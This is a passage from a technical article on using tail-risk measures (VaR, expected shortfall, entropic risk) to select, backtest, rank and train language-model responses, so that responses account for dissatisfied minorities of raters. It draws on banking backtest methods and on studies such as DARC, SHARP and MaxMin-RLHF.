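In their main experiment, they compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries. They required at least 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, with 95% confidence. The most helpful system prompt failed this requirement on new queries, while the one their method selected met it. The tail is taken across queries, and an automated model scored the toxicity, so the result doesn't show whether a minority disliked any particular answer, even though they describe the aim as protecting the worst-off users. The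 requirement is also a VaR, so it doesn't limit how toxic the worst 7.5% of answers can be.

An extension of the method covers cases where the test data differ from what the system will face. It reweights scored examples to resemble an unscored target set, then widens the limit to allow for errors in the weights. One experiment started from 40,000 ordinary queries and targeted 38,961 queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, which was wrong because the actual value was higher, at 0.00083. The corrected limit held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual value.

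The same steps could correct for a rating panel that differs from the user base, using raters' traits in place of queries. However, they depend on the same doubtful assumption as weighting raters by age or education.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) filters a model's answers without changing the model or its instructions. For each prompt, the model writes several responses and a machine scorer rates them. The system may use only responses whose machine scores are below a cut-off, and declines to answer if there are none. To set the cut-off, the developer collects human scores for a sample of prompts and records the worst human score among the responses that each possible cut-off would let through. The method then raises the cut-off as far as it can while keeping an upper limit on the ES of those worst scores below a target.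 The guarantee holds even if the machine scorer is wrong, but a poor scorer makes the system generate more responses before it finds an acceptable one.

They compare three ways of computing the limit. Two use worst-case distributions, as above, and hold for any sample size. The third adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample ES, where

standard error = standard deviation of max(loss, VaR) / [(1 − α) × √n]

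This limit is tighter, but it is guaranteed only as the sample grows, and it assumes a continuous distribution of losses. In tests with 10,000 prompts and the model Llama 2 7B, all three kept ES below the target, and the standard-error version did so with the fewest generated responses. The "human" scores came from an automated toxicity model, and the machine scorer was a deliberately biased version of that model.

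The standard-error formula is unsafe for a small rating table. For A, every value of max(loss, VaR) is 4, so the standard error is zero and the upper limit is 4.0, whereas the exact method gives 7.5. For B, the upper limit is 14, although the scale ends at 10. Anyone with about a hundred ratings should use a worst-case limit, even if it is loose.

This method measures the tail across prompts, and a response's human score can be the average of its annotators' ratings, which would give B a score of 1.36. A developer could replace that average with ES across the annotators. The guarantee would then cover only the ES of small panels, which is far too low on average for a B-type response.

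## Checking predicted tail scores against held-out raters

Suppose a predictor gives a new response a VaR of 4 and an ES of 6 at α = 0.95, and 500 people who played no part in training the predictor then rate the response. Comparing their ratings with the predictions is called a backtest. Banks have long checked VaR this way, by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. Checking ES is harder, and for several years experts disagreed about whether it was possible.

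### How Basel counts exceptions

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare each day's trading result with its model's one-day 99% VaR. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds VaR or if either figure is missing. The number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days determines a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
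|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model. An individual trading desk must switch to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps the chances of rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one both low. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but it has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more. If supervisors rejected models only at seven or more, they would have a 1.4% chance of rejecting an accurate model but a 37.5% chance of accepting one whose VaR covers only 97% of days. The amber zone starts at the lowest number of exceptions that an accurate model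 has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding, and the red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%.

The same rule works for ratings. With 500 independent ratings and α = 0.95, about 25 should exceed VaR, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.9. The amber zone starts at 33 and the red zone at 45. If 26 ratings exceed the predicted VaR of 4, the prediction passes, even if those 26 average 9 instead of the predicted 6, because the test uses only the number of ratings above VaR and not their size.

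### Why Basel still checks VaR

Basel sets capital by ES but still uses the VaR count as its check. Hull and White, in an article reprinted with Acerbi and Székely (2014), *Back-testing expected shortfall*, called this a "strange position" but gave reasons for it. A year of data contains few tail losses to average. The ES used to set capital also describes a period of market stress, and nobody has a second such period to test it on. This ES also assumes that some positions take much longer than a day to sell, and a bank's portfolio changes in the meantime. According to the same reprint, an unnamed European regulator conceded that the arrangement was "weird" but said the Committee had chosen to stay with a process it knew.

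None of these obstacles applies to a rating table. The developer can recruit more raters, and the response stays the same while they rate it.

Many people had the more basic objection that ES cannot be backtested because it is not elicitable (it has no scoring function of its own). Gary Dunn of Morgan Stanley said, "Expected shortfall is not elicitable, which means you can't back-test it." *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) made the narrower claim that ES cannot be backtested by comparing forecasting scores.

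Acerbi and Székely replied that elicitability matters for ranking several models, not for testing one. Basel's own VaR test counts exceptions and doesn't use a scoring function, even though VaR has one. Testing a single prediction requires only a statistic whose behaviour is known when the prediction is right. They were correct about this, and they supplied three such statistics.

### Three tests of expected shortfall

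Acerbi and Székely worked with profits, so their signs are reversed here, and a positive result means that the prediction was too low.

The *tail-size test* divides the average loss among the exceedances (the ratings above the predicted VaR) by the predicted ES and subtracts 1. It doesn't measure how many exceedances there are, so they need a separate count.

The *combined test* reflects both number and size:

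statistic = (sum of the losses above VaR) / [n × (1 − α) × ES] − 1

The *rank test* finds where each outcome falls in its predicted distribution. If the predictions are right, those positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test turns the positions back into losses and compares their ES with the average ES that evenly spread positions would give.

They simulated 250 days of losses to see how often each test rejects a bad forecast. In the results below, the forecast assumed a nearly normal distribution, and each test had about a 4% chance of rejecting a correct forecast.

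| What was wrong with the forecast | Tail-size test | Combined test | Rank test | VaR count at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses were 14% larger than forecast | – | 47.1% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| The tail was much fatter, with the same variance | – | 12.3% | 49.1% | 12.0% |
| The tail was much fatter, with the same VaR at 97.5% | 91.7% | 38.5% | 79.5% | 33.6% |

The tail-size test does not apply in the first two rows because the predicted VaR was also wrong. In the last row, which resembles the 26-rating case, the tail-size test is far better than the others.

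### Finding the significance level

For the 500 ratings, the combined test gives 26 × 9 / (25 × 6) − 1 = 0.56, where 0 is expected. To find out whether 0.56 could be chance, the developer can simulate:

1. Draw 500 ratings from the predicted distribution.
2. Calculate the statistic for them.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times. The share of results at or above 0.56 is the p-value.

The simulation needs a full predicted tail, which VaR and ES alone do not determine. In this example, the p-value is about 0.5% if the predicted tail losses are all 6, and about 0.9% if a third of them are 10 and the rest are barely above 4. The prediction fails in both cases at the usual 5% level, where the cut-off is about 0.36.

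Acerbi and Székely found that fixed cut-offs of 0.7 and 1.8 worked for most distributions over 250 days at the 97.5% level, so a bank would not have to store its full forecasts. A developer who used the 0.7 cut-off here would pass this prediction.

The tail-size test gives 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, which is much stronger evidence against the predictions than the combined test's result, although it looks weaker. If the predictions were right, the chance that 26 exceedances would average 9 or more is below one in a million, whatever the shape of the tail between 4 and 10. The combined test is less sensitive here because most of its random variation comes from the number of exceedances, which was within the expected range. For ratings, the count and tail-size tests together are therefore a better default than the combined test alone. Running each at the 2.5% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at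 5%.

### Ties at the predicted VaR

These tests assume that few ratings equal VaR, which is often false on a coarse scale. Response A has a VaR and an ES of 4, and none of its ratings is above 4, so the combined test would return −1 even for a correct prediction. Ties at VaR can also lower the expected count of ratings above it, so 500 ratings of B should include 20 above its VaR of 1, not 25.

Acerbi and Székely's correction gives ratings equal to VaR a partial weight:

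weight = (1 − α − predicted share above VaR) / (predicted share equal to VaR)

The weight for A is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. In a sample of 500 with 50 ratings of 4, the weighted sum is 50 × 0.5 × 4 = 100. The expected sum is 25 × 4 = 100, so the statistic is 0, as it should be.

It is simpler to test how far ratings exceed VaR, since a rating equal to VaR then adds nothing. Each rating gets the value

e = max(0, loss − VaR) / [(1 − α) × (ES − VaR)]

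which averages 1 if both predictions are right. For the 500 ratings, the average is 26 × 5 / (25 × 2) = 2.6. Even with the widest possible predicted tail, that is more than 4.6 standard deviations above 1.

By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, an error in the predicted VaR can only raise this test's result or leave it unchanged. The error can therefore cause a false alarm about the predicted ES, but it can't hide a predicted ES that is too low. Acerbi and Székely later built a backtest on this property, which they call the ridge mechanism.

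The formula divides by zero when the predicted VaR and ES are equal, as they are for A. The usual convention then treats any rating above VaR as infinite evidence against the prediction, so one mistaken rating of 10 would be enough to reject it. A developer can avoid this by testing a slightly higher ES, such as 4.5.

### Comparing two predictors

A prediction can pass all these tests and still be useless for choosing between responses. Suppose half of the responses are like A and half are like B, and a predictor gives every response the VaR and ES of all the ratings pooled together, which are 4 and 6.4. These predictions will match the pooled held-out ratings, but they don't distinguish A, whose correct VaR and ES are both 4, from B, whose correct VaR is 1 and ES is 8.2.

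Fissler and colleagues showed the same weakness in a simulation of asset returns whose mean changed every day. A method that ignored the daily mean passed the traditional tests, although a better method was available. The researchers proposed comparing each bank's model with a standard one. The test statistic is the difference between the two models' average joint penalties for VaR and ES, divided by its standard error.

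With the joint penalty for positive losses given earlier, the lazy predictor averages 2.86 and the correct predictions average 2.75. The difference would show up in a large enough sample. Elicitability also matters here, because the comparison needs a scoring function.

The result depends on the starting assumption. If the new model is assumed to be at least as good as the standard one, it stays in use unless the data show that it is worse. Under the opposite assumption, it is used only if the data show that it is better. Fissler and colleagues combined the two tests into green, amber and red zones, where amber means that the data rule out neither assumption. For a predictor that will guide training, the second, stricter assumption is more sensible, and a good standard model to compare it with is one that gives every response the same score.

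Comparative tests also catch predictions that are too high. A predictor that gives every response a VaR and an ES of 10 passes every test above. Bank supervisors tolerate overestimates because they lead banks to hold more capital, but a system that overestimates the ES of a good response may pick a worse one. For VaR alone, *Bet on Features* (2026) describes a two-sided check that also detects too few exceedances.

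### Checking ratings as they arrive

The tests so far assume a sample size chosen in advance. A developer who looks at the p-value after every 50 ratings and stops at the first one below 5% will reject correct predictions far more than 5% of the time.

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, solved this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the prediction. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and, before each rating, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. The rating then multiplies the capital by

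1 − λ + λ × e

where e is the value defined above. If VaR is right and ES is not too low, e averages at most 1, so no choice of stakes makes the capital grow on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A developer can check it after every rating, stop when it reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

In the running example, e is 50 for a rating of 9 and 0 for any rating of 4 or less. With λ fixed at 0.02, each rating of 9 multiplies the capital by 1.98 and each rating of 4 or less multiplies it by 0.98. If all 26 exceedances are 9s, the capital ends at about 3,600. If they are also evenly spaced, the capital passes 20 at the tenth exceedance, after about 190 ratings, so the remaining 310 ratings would have been unnecessary.

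That stake was a good guess, but Wang and colleagues' recommended method learns the stakes from earlier data and splits the capital between two strategies. One bases its stakes on past values of e, and the other recalculates e by applying the current prediction to past losses. Ruodu Wang reports that when they applied the method to NASDAQ returns from 2005 to 2021, it rejected forecasts based on a normal distribution within months of the 2007–2008 crisis but never rejected a deliberately cautious forecast.

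The test needs data to learn the stakes. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) estimates the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting underestimated risk, using simulated normal losses and ES at 0.95. When the predicted VaR and ES were both half the true values, 33 observations were enough. When both were 90% of the true values, the test needed 974. When the predicted VaR was right but the predicted gap between VaR and ES was only 40% of the true gap, as in the example here, it needed 469. These figures use a threshold of 3.5 instead of 20. In the paper's simulations, the lower threshold flagged correct forecasts less than 4% of the time, but there is no general guarantee that the rate will stay that low.

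The guarantee at 20 also requires the correct VaR. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, prove that using an estimated VaR can invalidate this guarantee even when the ES is correct. For independent losses, they use a separate sample to find a lower confidence limit for VaR. They then calculate the capital for every VaR from that limit up to the predicted ES and use the lowest result, after a small adjustment for the chance that the limit is wrong. They consider independent losses unrealistic in finance, but the assumption is reasonable when randomly chosen people each rate the same response once.

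### A check for entropic predictions

An entropic prediction is easier to test because it needs no VaR. If x is the predicted score, then

e = exp(θ × (loss − x))

averages exactly 1 when x is right and more than 1 when x is too low. Jiao, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures*, test the predicted mean of any non-negative quantity by dividing each outcome by the prediction. The formula above is their test applied to exp(θ × loss), and the same betting rule works with it.

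Suppose the predictor gives B a score of 5.22 at θ = 1, when the true score is 6.78. Over 500 ratings that include 20 tens, e averages 4.8. A simple count also indicates that the predicted score is too low. If the score were 5.22, at most 0.8% of users could give a 10, or about four in 500 rather than the 20 observed, because a larger share would push the score above 5.22 even if everyone else gave 0.

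Like the entropic training penalty, this check is very sensitive to mistaken ratings. If the predicted score is 1 and one rater enters 10 by accident, a stake of 0.02 turns a capital of 1 into 163. With a stake of 0.001, the capital rises only to about 9, but real prediction errors take longer to detect. Any rating that triggers an alarm on its own is worth confirming with the rater.

### Choosing the held-out raters

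The raters who check a response must not be the ones who helped select it. Suppose 20 candidate responses all have B's true distribution, and a separate panel of 100 people rates each one. There is an 84% chance that at least one panel contains at most one furious rater, which gives that response an ES of 2.8 or less. The developer would choose it and report that score, although its true ES is 8.2. A new panel would usually reveal the mistake by giving a higher ES.

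The developer should divide the raters into three groups before anyone looks at the ratings. The first group's ratings are used to train the predictor, the second's to select responses, and the third's only to check the results. Splitting individual ratings at random is not enough, because the same harsh rater could then appear in all three groups.

When raters score several responses each, one person's ratings may be related. If 100 people each rate five responses and the same people are always furious, the number of exceedances among the 500 ratings has a standard deviation of 10.9 instead of 4.9. A count of 36 would then be ordinary, although the limits for independent ratings would put it in the amber zone. For the simulated tests, the developer needs to resample people, keeping each person's ratings together. For the betting test, the developer can average each person's values of e and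 place one bet per person. If the predictions are adequate, the average still has an expected value of at most 1, however closely the person's ratings are related.

A predictor can also become wrong because the users change. The developer can't detect this by retesting an old panel, and so needs to keep recruiting new raters from current users. The stakes should also depend mostly on recent data. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a forecast that was too low only during certain periods. The capital passed 3.5 in 65% of runs when the stakes were based on the last 50 observations, compared with 36% when they were based on the whole history.

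Raters recruited for a check may also react differently from people using the product. The Basel rules address a similar problem in banking, where a bank's actual results include trades made after the model calculated VaR. They require banks to count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if their positions had stayed the same, and to use the higher count. A developer could run the check on both paid raters and users who rate responses in their own conversations, and investigate if the prediction fails for either group.

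## What happened when tail measures were used to select and rank responses

Researchers have used tail measures to pick responses and to rank and train models. In several trials the cautious method beat the usual one even when judged by the average, but very little of the evidence concerns dissatisfied minorities of raters.

### Selecting responses with DARC

DARC is the decoder that Zou and colleagues built around the entropic measure. A language model writes several candidate responses to a prompt, and DARC picks one of them without retraining the model. In terms of losses, it has three versions:

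- The plain rule picks the candidate with the lowest entropic score, with θ = 1 by default.
- The capped rule first discards candidates whose entropic risk premium, the gap between the entropic score and the mean, is above a limit.
- The tie-break rule takes all candidates whose entropic score is within 0.25 of the best and picks the one with the smallest standard deviation.

By default, the cap is the 25th percentile of premiums among candidates for the same prompt. The least divisive quarter still passes even if every candidate is divisive, so the cap does not set an absolute limit on anyone's anger.

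In the human trial, five people rated each candidate from 0 to 10. The raters who selected a response did not evaluate it. Responses picked by the baseline, which chooses the candidate with the best average score, had a mean human score of 7.56, compared with 7.84 for the plain rule and 8.08 for the tie-break rule. The table converts these scores to losses and adds the results for high-disagreement prompts, the 20% of prompts on which opinions differed most.

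| Selection rule | Mean loss, all prompts | ES over prompts (α = 0.90), all prompts | Mean loss, high disagreement | ES over prompts (α = 0.90), high disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 2.44 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 3.90 |
| Plain entropic | 2.16 | 2.64 | 1.82 | 2.57 |
| Capped | 2.17 | 2.54 | 1.89 | 2.65 |
| Tie-break | 1.92 | 2.38 | 1.66 | 2.40 |

The average standard deviation across raters also fell, from 0.67 to 0.60 with the plain rule and 0.55 with the tie-break rule.

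Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A second comparison, over 500 prompts, gives mean improvements of only 0.10 and 0.13 for what appear to be the plain and tie-break rules, instead of 0.28 and 0.52. Zou and colleagues also report a trade-off score, the mean minus about twice the standard deviation, but two of DARC's scores on the high-disagreement prompts are about 0.3 higher than that formula gives. The results are consistent in direction, but their size is uncertain.

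### Why a cautious rule raised the mean

If the same ratings had been used to select and evaluate the responses, no rule could have beaten the baseline on the mean, because the baseline picks the response with the highest mean. The improvement must come from a difference between the scores used for selection and those used for evaluation.

One possible difference is chance. Suppose the candidates' true mean losses vary around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and four people rate each candidate. One response averages 1.8, and its ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Another averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first average has a standard error of 1 point and the second only 0.25, so the first is much less reliable. If the true means and the rating errors follow bell curves, the best estimates of the true means are 2.36 and 2.10. The baseline picks the first response,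 although new raters would on average prefer the second.

Zou and colleagues make a similar argument using a confidence bound. The bound penalises the standard deviation with a weight proportional to √(log(K/δ)/n), where K is the number of candidates, n is the number of raters and δ is the permitted chance of error. This penalty shrinks as more people rate each response, whereas the entropic measure penalises disagreement however many raters there are. If DARC raised the mean only because five ratings are noisy, the advantage would disappear with a large panel.

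The selection scores may also have come from a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. The tie-break rule's headline results are identical to those in another of the paper's comparisons, where the picks were made with a reward model. If so, the baseline may have picked the responses that the reward model overrated most, and a more cautious rule would avoid some of them.

The results for a competing method support this explanation. Best-of-Poisson takes a random subset of the candidates and picks the one with the best average score, ignoring disagreement. If the selection scores were sound, discarding candidates at random should slightly reduce quality. Instead, the mean human score rose from 7.56 to 7.79, most of the plain entropic rule's improvement. DARC also slightly lowered the reward model's own average, as would be expected of a cautious rule. In one test with Llama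 3.1 8B, that average fell from 4.52 to 4.25 with the plain rule and to 4.38 with the tie-break rule.

Combining DARC with a model trained to tolerate mislabelled preferences gave a similar result. The tie-break rule lowered the human mean only slightly, from 8.17 to 8.15, but cut ES over prompts from 2.80 to 2.40.

A third explanation is that raters disagree about faulty responses. One prompt asked for the third verse of a Rick Astley song that has no third verse. The baseline's response invented a structure for the song and printed lyrics, and its five losses were 7, 5, 4, 7 and 4. Some of the first five raters had noticed the invention or the copyright problem and others had not. The response picked by the tie-break rule said there was no third verse, and none of its losses was above 3. In this case, choosing a response with less disagreement also avoided an error, and that has little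 to do with protecting people with unusual tastes.

The improvement was greatest on contested prompts. When Zou and colleagues sorted prompts by how much raters disagreed about the baseline's response, the tie-break rule cut the mean loss by 0.13 in the least contested fifth and by 1.04 in the most contested fifth. Part of that pattern could be an artefact, because one harsh rating raises both the standard deviation and the mean loss. The most contested fifth will therefore contain responses that happened to get a harsh rater, and almost any replacement for those would tend to look better.

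### What DARC shows about angry minorities

Zou and colleagues compute the ES figures in the table above by averaging the evaluation ratings for each chosen response and then taking the worst tenth of prompts, so the figures may not show when a minority of raters is angry about a response.

Five raters are also too few to represent a 5% minority, and splitting their ratings between selection and evaluation would leave even fewer for each.

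The candidates probably included few responses like B anyway. If one of five raters gives a loss of 10 and the others give 1, the variance is 16.2. On the benchmark used for the human trial, the variance of the most disputed candidate for each prompt averaged only 0.65. Since variances cannot be negative, at most 4% of prompts could have had a candidate with such a split.

The checks on raters may also have removed some dissenters. Zou and colleagues scored a set of test items themselves and excluded raters who differed from them by more than one point on over a fifth of the items. This excludes careless raters, but also careful raters with unusual standards, whom a rater tail is supposed to represent.

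One example does show real disagreement among raters. The prompt asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates Americans' rights. The baseline chose a forceful attack on the agency, with losses of 1, 9, 4, 5 and 6. The tie-break rule chose a calm legal explanation, with losses of 3, 2, 2, 4 and 3, which cut the mean from 5.0 to 2.8. No rater hated the explanation, though one rater had liked the attack more than anyone liked the explanation. The mean and the entropic measure are both lower for the explanation, so the example does not show what happens when protecting a minority makes the average worse.

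### Using rewording in place of raters

Human ratings are too expensive for everyday use, so the scalable version of DARC estimates disagreement without them. Another language model rewords each candidate response about eight times while keeping its meaning, and a reward model scores every version. DARC uses the spread of those scores as a proxy for disagreement among human raters. This adds about 2% to the time needed to produce a response, because writing the candidates takes far longer than scoring them.

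The substitute worked moderately well for finding contested prompts. Its rank correlation with the standard deviation of human ratings was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for the average reward and the response's length. Of the 100 prompts it marked as most contested, 64 were also among the 100 with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance.

The spread of the reward model's scores across rewordings measures how sensitive the model is to wording, which can differ from how much raters disagree. For a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, raters agreed completely that the response was good, but the reward model's scores varied by more than three points between rewordings. Raters disagreed strongly about another response, a probability calculation that broke off before the final answer (standard deviation 1.64), but the reward model gave every rewording the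 same score.

It is sensible to avoid responses whose reward model scores change with wording, because those scores are unreliable. But if a response would make 4% of users furious and the reward model never learned what angers them, rewording cannot reveal the problem. Zou and colleagues describe the rewording score as a way to screen prompts and say that it is not a calibrated estimate of disagreement.

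### Ranking models with SHARP

In SHARP, Abhishek and colleagues rank 11 models by ES at 0.95 over 901 socially sensitive prompts. Judges score each response for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information, and a formula combines the four scores into one. Each model's worst 5% contains about 45 prompts.

The paper's results do not support its abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The table shows four pairs of models with similar means.

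| Models | Mean | ES over prompts (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.449 and 0.463 | 3.78 and 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B | 0.560 and 0.589 | 3.87 and 3.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat | 1.209 and 1.296 | 5.29 and 5.73 |
| DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large | 1.296 and 1.322 | 5.73 and 5.99 |

The tail scores differ by less than 9% in every pair. Across all 11 models, the highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, and the highest ES is five times the lowest.

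The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the 95% confidence interval for their difference in ES (−0.23 to 1.25) includes zero, although Abhishek and colleagues present them as a case where the tail changes the decision. The two rankings differ only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which swap second and third place. Each model's 95% interval contains the other's ES, so that swap could also be due to chance.

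The paper recommends that developers set a limit on ES and reject any model above it. For these 11 models, almost any ES limit admits the same models as some limit on the mean. The only exception is an ES limit between 3.50 and 3.78, which admits Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas the two models with the lowest means are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Other ways of combining the scores also gave similar rankings. The ES ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking by average probability of any harm, and 0.955 with an ES ranking based only on each prompt's most harmful dimension. The choice of which harms to combine can therefore matter as much as the choice between a mean and a tail measure.

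The tail score was more useful for identifying what to fix. Unreliable information contributed 33% of the tail score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most of any dimension, and bias contributed 44% for Llama 3.3 70B.

ES and the mean could still disagree about responses. The 11 models differ greatly in overall quality, and a model that is worse on most prompts will usually be worse on its worst prompts too. Candidate responses to one prompt need not follow that pattern, as A and B show.

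SHARP also used no human raters. Two of its three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models being judged, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first. The ranking stayed similar when Abhishek and colleagues left out any one judge. They also warn that a low harm score may mean the model refused to answer. A developer who selects models by such a score should also measure helpfulness.

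### Training on the worst outputs

Tail measures can also change how a model learns. In standard training from human feedback, a reward model scores the model's responses, and training raises the average score while keeping the model close to its original version. Risk-averse fine-tuning, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains on the lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and improves their average score. The developer fixes the tail level, the share of responses that count as lowest-scoring, in advance.

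*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes the tail level an input, so one model can be more or less cautious on request. During training, a second network estimates the VaR for each prompt and tail level. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then gives the training signal, which penalises responses by how much worse they are than that threshold.

One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier estimated the probability that each review was positive. The table gives ES over outputs, with this probability converted to a loss from 0 to 10, where 10 means certainly not positive.

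| Model | Worst 20% (α = 0.80) | Worst 40% (α = 0.60) | Worst 60% (α = 0.40) | Worst 80% (α = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 7.1 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| A separate model for each level | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Training for the worst 90%, which is close to training for the average, greatly improved the broad score but made the worst fifth of outputs worse than before training. Training for the worst 10% improved every column, though it left the broad score a point higher than training for the worst 90% did. For most of the trained models, these scores varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

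There was no such trade-off on a task about avoiding harmful responses, where results varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. The model trained for the worst 10% beat the one trained for the worst 90% by 2.9 points on the worst fifth of outputs and by 0.4 points on the worst four-fifths. Whether caution lowers average performance therefore depends on the task.

The risk-conditioned model nearly matched the separately trained ones at tail levels it had not seen in training. When an AI judge compared their outputs, the separate models won between 49% and 56% of the time. Stating the tail level in the prompt of an untrained model worked much worse. The main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters, and further tests used models with up to 8 billion.

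All of these tails consist of outputs rather than raters, so a reward that predicts the average rating would still hide a minority's anger. A developer could replace that reward with a predicted ES across raters, and training would then improve the outputs that are worst for their unhappiest readers. The rest of the method would stay the same, but it would depend on a predictor that can detect what angers a small group.

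### Training for the worst-off group

In MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, the tail consists of people. The method divides the annotators into groups, trains a separate reward model for each, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average. In theory, this objective protects a group of any size.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested what happens when the minority is small. They repeated an experiment with film reviews in which most annotators preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones.

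| Minority's share of annotators | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 20% | Scores fall as the share shrinks, far below what training with the minority's true preferences achieves | Results are also below what is possible |
| About 20% or more | Some form of parity with the majority | Some form of parity with the minority |

The method fails because it learns each group's preferences only from that group's data. In the statistical bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 4% of the data has an error about five times as large as it would have if its reward model learned from the whole dataset. Training depends on the reward model of the worst-off group, so mistakes in that model can harm the majority without helping the minority.

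Their alternative assumes that groups share many values. It learns a common set of features from everyone and then estimates only how much weight each group gives to each feature, which takes much less data. On sentiment, mathematics and dialogue tasks, it improved the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It would help less if a minority cared about something that nobody else's ratings reflected, such as a phrase that offends only them.

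Both methods need to know each annotator's group or infer it by clustering. Zou and colleagues note that group-robust preference optimisation, a related way of protecting minority groups, also needs this information. Like ES over named groups, both methods can miss furious people who are scattered across mostly contented groups.

A developer can soften the max–min rule by applying the entropic measure to the groups' scores. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) includes this option for combining several reward functions. The paper also shows that a compromise is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, one camp wants 0, the other wants 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. A single response at the midpoint gives both camps a loss of 0.25. If the system writes two responses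 and each person receives the one that suits them better, the best policy spreads its responses evenly along the line. The expected loss then falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, for both camps. This works only when the system can tell what each user wants or let them choose.

### The missing comparison of VaR, ES and the entropic measure

None of these trials calculates VaR, ES and entropic scores from the same large panel of raters and then checks each measure's choices with other raters. Zou and colleagues came closest by comparing ES with the entropic measure on reward-model scores for reworded responses, but they did not include VaR.

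In that test, picking by ES lowered the average reward by 0.58 and improved the worst tenth of prompts by 0.05. The plain entropic rule did better on both, lowering the average by 0.39 and improving the worst tenth by 0.27. But the ES rule used the worst 10% of about nine scores, which amounts to the single worst score. Zou and colleagues also tuned θ on separate data but left the ES rule's tail level fixed. This is mild evidence for the entropic measure as a guard against an unreliable reward model, but not evidence about people.

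A trial with five raters per response could not answer the question either. Suppose random panels of five rate A and B, and we select the response with the lower score on a given measure. The table shows how often we would select B with each measure.

| Measure | 5 raters per response | 100 raters per response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82% | almost 100% |
| VaR (α = 0.95) | 82% | 79% |
| ES (α = 0.95) | 82% | 9% |
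| Entropic measure (θ = 1) | 82% | 2% |

With five raters, all four measures nearly always select the same response. If nobody on the panel is furious, B scores better on every measure, and if one person is furious, A usually scores better even on the mean. The measures select different responses only when the panel is large enough to show that the furious raters are a small minority.

The DICES safety data could be used for part of the missing trial, because the same 104 people judged every conversation. Researchers could rank the conversations by each measure using ratings from half of the panel, then check which rankings the other half reproduced. However, a random half would have about a 12% chance of including nobody from a 4% minority. Testing how well the measures select responses would also require several responses to the same prompt, each rated by a panel about as large as the full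 DICES panel.
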